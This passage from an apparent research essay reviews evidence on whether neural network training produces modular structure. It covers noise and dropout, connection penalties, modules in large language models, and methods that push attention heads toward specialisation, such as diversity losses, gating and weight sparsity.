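A linear example shows why the type of noise matters. Suppose a network has to copy two inputs, one of which is always 1 and the other 0. In the separate solution, each hidden unit copies one input. In the mixed solution, the units compute $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, and the next layer recovers the inputs. The added error, in units of σ², is:

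| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Variance proportional to activity (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Variance proportional to squared activity (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

With α = 1, mixing is worse than specialising because two moderately active units produce more noise in total than one fully active unit. With α = 2, the two are equally good in a linear network, and Qian and colleagues found no modules in that case. With nonlinear units, as in their main experiment, the two are no longer equal. In their experiments, units that level off at high activity, such as tanh units, became less modular than ReLU units.

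Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added the formula itself, summed over layers, as a penalty. This "weighted-activity" penalty also produced modules, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. Dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training, produced modules as well. If each unit has a 5% chance of being dropped, the variance of the resulting noise is $0.05h^2$, so it behaves like noise with α = 2.

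SGD's noise affects the weight updates rather than the units' activity. In the copying example, if the labels are equally noisy in every direction, SGD's entropic term is the same for separate and mixed units, because it depends only on the total squared activity and the total squared weights, and mixing changes neither. So these experiments don't show that SGD's noise favours modules. Dropout is the closest counterpart in transformer training to noise in the units' activity, but Qian and colleagues tested it on individual units, not on heads.

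Too much noise also harms performance. In small networks, stronger noise made the channels more separate but increased the test error.

The penalty also needs a lot of data to work. The network needs examples that are close together in all the inputs to learn that an output doesn't depend on one of them. If ten values per input are enough, four inputs require 10,000 combinations and eight require 100 million. Qian and colleagues found this kind of exponential growth in their experiments. Noise or a penalty can therefore favour a modular solution without making it easy to find.

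### Changing goals and connection costs

Biologists have proposed other causes of modularity and tested them by evolving small networks through mutation and selection. One proposed cause is an environment in which goals change but have parts in common. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of a tiny image. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on at least one side. They reported that the networks developed a module for each half, so only the final step had to change when the goal did.

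A 2022 project on selection theorems, which concern the internal structures a selection process tends to favour, could not reproduce this result. Its networks stayed non-modular under many settings, although its selection procedure was simpler than the original. The team suggested that repeatedly switching between the same two goals may favour networks tuned to that switch, whether or not they are modular. A better test might use many goals that share parts and rarely repeat any of them.

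SGD partly reproduces the changing goals of the evolutionary experiments, because each batch gives a slightly different loss. But batches usually change at every step, which is too fast for the network to adapt to each one, so training mostly follows the average loss. The entropic term also penalises large gradients on individual batches, whereas a network that has to adapt quickly to a new goal benefits from a large gradient after the goal changes. Training on long blocks of different data would be closer to the evolutionary experiments.

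Another proposed cause of modularity is a penalty on connections. In 2013, Clune and colleagues evolved networks for a similar image task and found that this penalty produced modules even when the goal stayed fixed. The modular networks also adapted faster when the goal later changed.

Plain SGD has no such penalty, but developers can add one. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks by gradient descent to compute five functions of two numbers, such as their sum and product. They compared training with no penalty, with a penalty on squared weights, and with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and pushes many of them to zero.

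Shi and colleagues looked for modules by silencing weights one at a time, or estimating the effect of doing so, and measuring how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single function. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. Weights in early layers were still shared more widely across functions. Squared weight penalties produced larger, less specialised groups of weights.

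They also removed all but the weights that mattered most for one function. With the L1 penalty, the remaining network still computed that function well but did worse on the others. A small transformer gave similar results, but the groups consisted of individual weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether its attention heads specialised.

Qian and colleagues got a less favourable result from an L1 penalty. In a linear network that copied its inputs, the penalty removed many connections but did not produce modules. The results may differ partly because Shi and colleagues looked for weights that matter for one function, while Qian and colleagues looked for groups of units with separate inputs. A network can have few connections and still lack such groups.

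In unpenalised training, the closest thing to a connection cost is the implicit bias towards sparse solutions in some linear models. As described earlier, weight decay favours separate attention heads in some cases, but a penalty on squared weights did not produce modules in either of these experiments.

### Are modular solutions easier to learn?

The argument from conflicting updates suggests that modular networks should learn faster. Bullinaria tested this with a small vision task in which a network receives one of nine shapes at one of nine positions and must output both the shape and its position. Each hidden unit could connect to the shape outputs, the position outputs or both.

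The simulation evolved a population of 200 networks, which inherited their architecture and learning rates but learned their weights by gradient descent. The networks that performed best were more likely to reproduce. With a squared-error loss and 18 hidden units, the population evolved toward separate units for shape and position.

With a cross-entropy loss, every hidden unit served both outputs. These non-modular networks were clearly better at learning than the modular ones that had evolved under squared error. When Bullinaria doubled the number of hidden units, the networks trained with cross-entropy still shared every unit, while the squared-error results varied between runs.

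I think this is a serious problem for the claim that separate modules generally make learning easier. Conflicting updates do occur, but the harm they do depends on the loss function and the network's size, and it can be smaller than the benefit of sharing. But these networks are tiny, and the two tasks use the same image. Tasks with less in common might give a different result.

A modular solution may also be better but hard to reach. In an earlier study of networks with fixed connections, Tosh and McNally found that modular networks with 145 units performed slightly better than non-modular ones of the same size. Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, then let the connections evolve through small mutations. In every setting, the networks settled into non-modular solutions that small changes could not improve. Copying existing parts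 of a network seemed to offer a way to escape these solutions.

Gradient descent also makes gradual changes, so it could have the same difficulty. But Tosh used random mutation and selection rather than gradients. In a network with thousands of weights, gradient descent can find a slight improvement that random mutation would probably miss, so we can't infer from this result how often SGD gets stuck.

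### Do modular solutions generalise better?

There are stronger arguments that modular networks generalise well once they exist. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2025) shows theoretically that, on modular tasks, the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions for non-modular networks but stays constant for modular ones. This is because each module can learn its part without seeing every combination of the other inputs.

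Qian and colleagues tested a related claim by building the separation into the architecture. They trained networks to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. Networks with a separate channel for each input usually predicted the function correctly when the inputs had opposite signs, although two or three runs out of 20 learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well. Fully connected networks also fitted the training data but did much worse on inputs of opposite sign. The researchers found the same difference with other functions of similar structure.

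Better generalisation does not by itself make gradient descent choose a modular solution, because two networks that fit the training data equally well have the same training loss, however they perform on new data. But language models are often trained on new text at each step, so a solution that generalises better will tend to have a lower loss on the next batch. If the modular solution generalises better, gradient descent can therefore favour it without an implicit bias.

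Modular networks also generalise better only when their modules match the structure of the task. In experiments by Saxe and colleagues, a shared pathway let networks handle new combinations of input and output, and a separate pathway for each task would have prevented this.

### Modules in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that large networks become modular without explicit pressure to do so. The researchers studied six language models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most.

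On average, two tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Han and colleagues then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5% on tasks in different areas. GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

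The separation is far from complete. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would share almost no neurons, so an overlap of 3.0% means that different areas still have many important neurons in common.

Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference, both when the model processes several kinds of information at once and when it learns. People use gated experts for a similar reason. The loss explains the separation if interference makes predictions worse, and the path of training explains it if interference slows learning. The study doesn't compare the model with equally accurate ones that share more neurons, so it can't show that the optimiser favours separation at equal loss.

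The result could also be consistent with the neural race. Arithmetic problems in words and in symbols can use much of the same computation, so sharing neurons would speed up learning. Arithmetic and judging someone's feelings probably have much less in common. The race would then lead to sharing within each area but little between them, which is roughly what Han and colleagues found.

### Modules that single neurons do not show

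Some networks may seem non-modular only because researchers examine individual neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They looked for pairs of components where removing one harms only one task and removing the other harms only a second task. They compared two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

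Saha and colleagues found that removing sets of individual neurons from networks with tanh units gave a separation score of 0.00. Removing groups of directions in the space of all neurons' activity raised the score to 0.37 when the directions were at right angles to each other, and to 0.47 without that restriction. Networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, already scored 0.59 for individual neurons.

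A search over directions has many more candidates than a search over neurons, so we should expect part of the higher score. But Saha and colleagues also tested the directions by removing them from the running network, which is better evidence than a correlation. The early reports of distributed hidden layers may therefore have missed modules that correspond to directions rather than individual neurons.

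We can't choose the directions so freely for attention heads, because each head has its own softmax, and rotating or mixing heads generally changes what the layer computes. A model can also keep separate information in separate directions while shared attention circuits update all of it. So modular directions in a network's activity are not evidence that its heads are specialised.

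## What happens when training is pushed toward separate heads?

Researchers have tried to make heads more distinct with penalties, gates and limits on the number of connections, and their results are also evidence about ordinary training. If a penalty changes how heads divide the work but barely changes the loss, the new division was possible all along, but ordinary training did not produce it. This inference is weaker when the method also gives the model more heads, more training or new abilities. Many of these methods also make heads differ without ensuring that each has one job.

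### Penalties on similar heads

A diversity loss penalises heads for resembling each other. Audhkhasi, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested several in a speech-recognition model with 17 attention layers of eight heads. For a layer with *N* heads, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{m\neq n}d(m,n)^2,$$

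where *d*(*m*, *n*) is the cosine similarity of two heads, averaged over the recording. It is 1 for identical attention patterns and 0 for patterns that don't overlap.

The penalty reduced the attention patterns' total score over all layers from about 6 to 0.4, which corresponds to a drop in typical similarity from about 0.65 to about 0.17. The share of words the model got wrong also fell, from 5.1% to 4.8% on the harder of two development sets, but only from 5.2% to 5.1% on the harder test set. Giving the heads different kinds of attention, such as shorter windows, brought no clear improvement.

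So ordinary training had produced overlapping heads even though more distinct ones worked at least as well. Audhkhasi and colleagues conclude that heads become highly correlated during training. But their scores come from the end of training, so they show that trained heads are similar without showing that training made them similar. Heads with random starting weights usually overlap even more than trained heads, because they spread their attention almost evenly.

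Penalising similar queries, keys, values or head outputs also reduced errors by about as much. These results are harder to interpret because rotating a head's internal coordinates can change its similarity to other heads without changing its function. Two heads that do the same thing can therefore have a similarity near zero, so some of the benefit may come from the general effect of an extra penalty rather than from heads taking on more distinct functions.

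Making heads differ can also reduce accuracy. *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026) found that a similar penalty made the heads' attention less alike in a hand-gesture classifier but cut accuracy from 92.05% to 87.50%. Some of the overlap between heads seems to have been useful.

Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, fine-tuned a small language model with two penalties on the heads of one layer. Its average score on tests for false or made-up answers was 8% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, while its loss on Wikipedia text was almost the same (0.786 bits per byte instead of 0.784). The heads formed groups rather than all moving apart. Their coupling, a measure of how similar their output weights and gradients are, grew stronger within groups but stayed about the same between them.

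Part of this pattern may come from the analysis. Chakrabarti and Balachundar found the groups by clustering the final couplings, so pairs whose coupling had risen were more likely to be put in the same group. One of their penalties is also lowest when corresponding features of two heads agree perfectly, so it does not simply push heads to differ.

Researchers can instead assign a job to a head. *Improving Transformer-based End-to-End Speaker Diarization by Assigning Auxiliary Losses to Attention Heads* (2023) does this for the task of working out who speaks when in a recording. The researchers selected heads that attend almost entirely to the current moment, assuming they were redundant, and trained them to track speech activity or overlapping speech. This worked better than giving the same jobs to arbitrarily chosen heads, particularly for speech activity. Because the researchers chose the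 division of labour, the result is weak evidence about which one training would produce on its own.

### A penalty that separates some jobs and not others

Anthropic's penalty on the product of each head's query-key and output-value norms, described earlier, is meant to give each head one job without specifying the jobs. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 research update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wanted the penalty to put independent skip-trigrams in separate heads but keep induction in one head.

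Suppose the power β in the penalty is 3/4 and every direction a head uses has size 1. Four skip-trigrams together need four query-key directions and four output-value directions, but each skip-trigram uses only one of each. An induction head might also need four of each, because it has to compare tokens along all four query-key directions and, after any match, may have to copy information along any of the four output-value directions.

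| Arrangement | Penalty for four skip-trigrams | Penalty for induction |
|---|---|---|
| One head | (4 × 4)^(3/4) = 8 | (4 × 4)^(3/4) = 8 |
| Four heads | 4 × (1 × 1)^(3/4) = 4 | 4 × (4 × 1)^(3/4) ≈ 11.3 |

Splitting the skip-trigrams halves the penalty, but splitting induction across four heads raises it. Each head copies a quarter of the information but still requires the whole matching mechanism to locate it. Jermyn and colleagues expect this result when the two parts of the induction head act in mostly separate subspaces.

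Jermyn and colleagues took a layer from a trained model and trained a much wider replacement, with many more heads, to produce the same outputs under this penalty, rather than training a language model with the penalty from the start. Some of the new heads implemented specific skip-trigrams and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were "always somewhat messy". The researchers mainly suspect that they had not optimised the training well. Large numbers of heads were difficult to train efficiently, and there was no clear measure for comparing versions of the penalty. They moved on to simpler experiments and present all of this as preliminary work.

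In one of those experiments, which is more informative about ordinary training, researchers used 100,000 features to imitate a layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could use its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also linked unrelated tokens more often. This suggests that ordinary training had spread some roles over several heads, although that conclusion depends on how finely the method divides the roles.

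A penalty on one layer may also miss roles that are spread over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues needed about half as many active features to describe the value vectors of two layers together as to describe each layer separately.

The gated attention blocks described earlier separated roles more cleanly, but only in toy models. Each gate takes a value from 0 to 1 for every pair of positions and scales the head's attention between them. A penalty discourages several heads from connecting the same two positions, because it is about 1.6 times as large for two half-open gates as for one fully open gate. In one test, an ordinary layer with four heads had learned five skip-trigram rules, one of which depended on all four heads. The gated replacement had eight heads and used a separate one for each rule. The original layer had too few heads to do this, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary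 training avoids giving each rule its own head.

### Heads that can switch off

Gates can also be part of a language model from the start of training. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output $Y_h$ of each head by a gate that depends on the current token:

$$Y_h'=Y_h\odot\sigma(XW_h).$$

The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, and $W_h$ contains trainable weights. The gate can be one number for the whole head or a separate number for each dimension of its output. When no token is useful to a head, an ordinary head often puts most of its attention on the first token, while a gated head can reduce its output to nearly zero.

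Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Gate | Added parameters | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| One number per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| One number per output dimension of each head | 201 million | 5.761 | 4.8% |
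| One number per output dimension, shared by all heads | 201 million | 5.801 | 30.1% |

Gating increased running time by less than 2%. Extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement, since adding 201 million parameters as query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

When Qiu and colleagues made all the heads share a gate, much more attention stayed on the first token. Letting heads switch off at different times therefore seems to help, as we would expect if they were specialised. But the study measured how sparse the gates were, not what each head did. Gating also lowered the loss by about 0.045, so the gated and ungated models are not two arrangements with equal loss. In the single-location model of Sagitova and colleagues, heads that could switch off still learned mixtures of features, and only Bayes-softmax, which makes heads compete, separated them.

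Differential attention, in which each head subtracts one attention pattern from another, also reduces overlap between heads. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) found that differential heads were less alike than ordinary ones and contributed more evenly to the result.

Ordinary heads sometimes perform this subtraction in pairs. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) found such a pair in each of three language models that transcribe speech. On the speech input, one head's output was approximately a negative multiple of the other's. The pair focused more sharply on the previous word than the first head did alone, though only slightly in one model. A single head in a differential architecture could do what the pair does, so whether a role counts as shared depends partly on how the architecture defines a head.

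### Training with very few weights

The most drastic intervention removes nearly all the connections. A unit with few connections has little scope to take part in many unrelated computations. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping gradually fewer as training went on. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

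For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task, replacing everything else with its average activity. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with similar training loss.

One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. A single head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, using one query-key channel and one value channel. The whole circuit has nine connections. In another task, one head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later head uses the average to decide whether a list is nested. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors.

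The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method, perhaps spread over more units. The sparse models still aren't fully modular, because some of their units contribute to several tasks, especially in more complex circuits.

These models are weak evidence about what gradient descent favours by default, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also raises its loss, although a larger model can compensate. The results show that a more modular network can reach the same loss as an ordinary one, but not that it can do so with the same size and training compute.

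The small circuits may also misrepresent what the heads do. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse training usually leads to smaller circuits, but found problems with the search for them. In one model, a head attended strongly to a person's name to choose between "he" and "she", but in the extracted circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only values that respond to names.

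The search could even find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. A circuit of about 30 units achieved more than 95% accuracy, while around 10 units achieved a similar loss on the real pronoun task. Drori objects to the search, not to sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the text where this changed the predictions, and tested the description on new text. By their strictest measure, the descriptions held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a model's parts easier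 to understand. But they sampled weights only from the feed-forward layers, so we can't tell whether the attention heads had become more specialised.

### Removing connections after training

The best evidence that ordinary training spreads work more widely than necessary comes from models that had already finished training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added an on-off gate to every connection between two positions in each head. They then continued training to minimise the number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target τ:

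$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau,$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer *l* and CE is the usual next-token loss. The training procedure increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below the target and relaxes it when the loss is too high.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left open |
|---|---|---|---|
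| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. In GPT-2, the average head now reads from no position at all for most tokens.

Draye and colleagues then counted how many heads they needed to account for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when it copies a sequence of letters. They needed 61 heads in the original model and nine in the sparse one, and most of those nine had clear induction patterns. Across the other tasks and both models, the original versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones. The penalty applies to the number of connections between positions, not the number of heads, so the concentration in fewer heads was a side effect.

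A much more concentrated arrangement therefore had almost the same loss, but ordinary training had not reached it. I think this is hard to reconcile with a strong general bias toward using as few heads as possible for each task. It is weaker evidence about specialisation, because Draye and colleagues counted the heads used for each task but not the tasks each head performs, so the nine copying heads could each perform other tasks too.

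The models being compared also don't have quite the same loss. The gates let a head output exactly zero, which an ordinary softmax head can't do by changing its attention alone, and the sparse models had extra training. An experiment could remove the penalty from a sparse model, keep the gates, and continue training. If copying spread back to dozens of heads while the loss hardly changed, the optimiser would have a bias toward sharing. If copying stayed in nine heads, the original spread would probably reflect where training began and the path it took.
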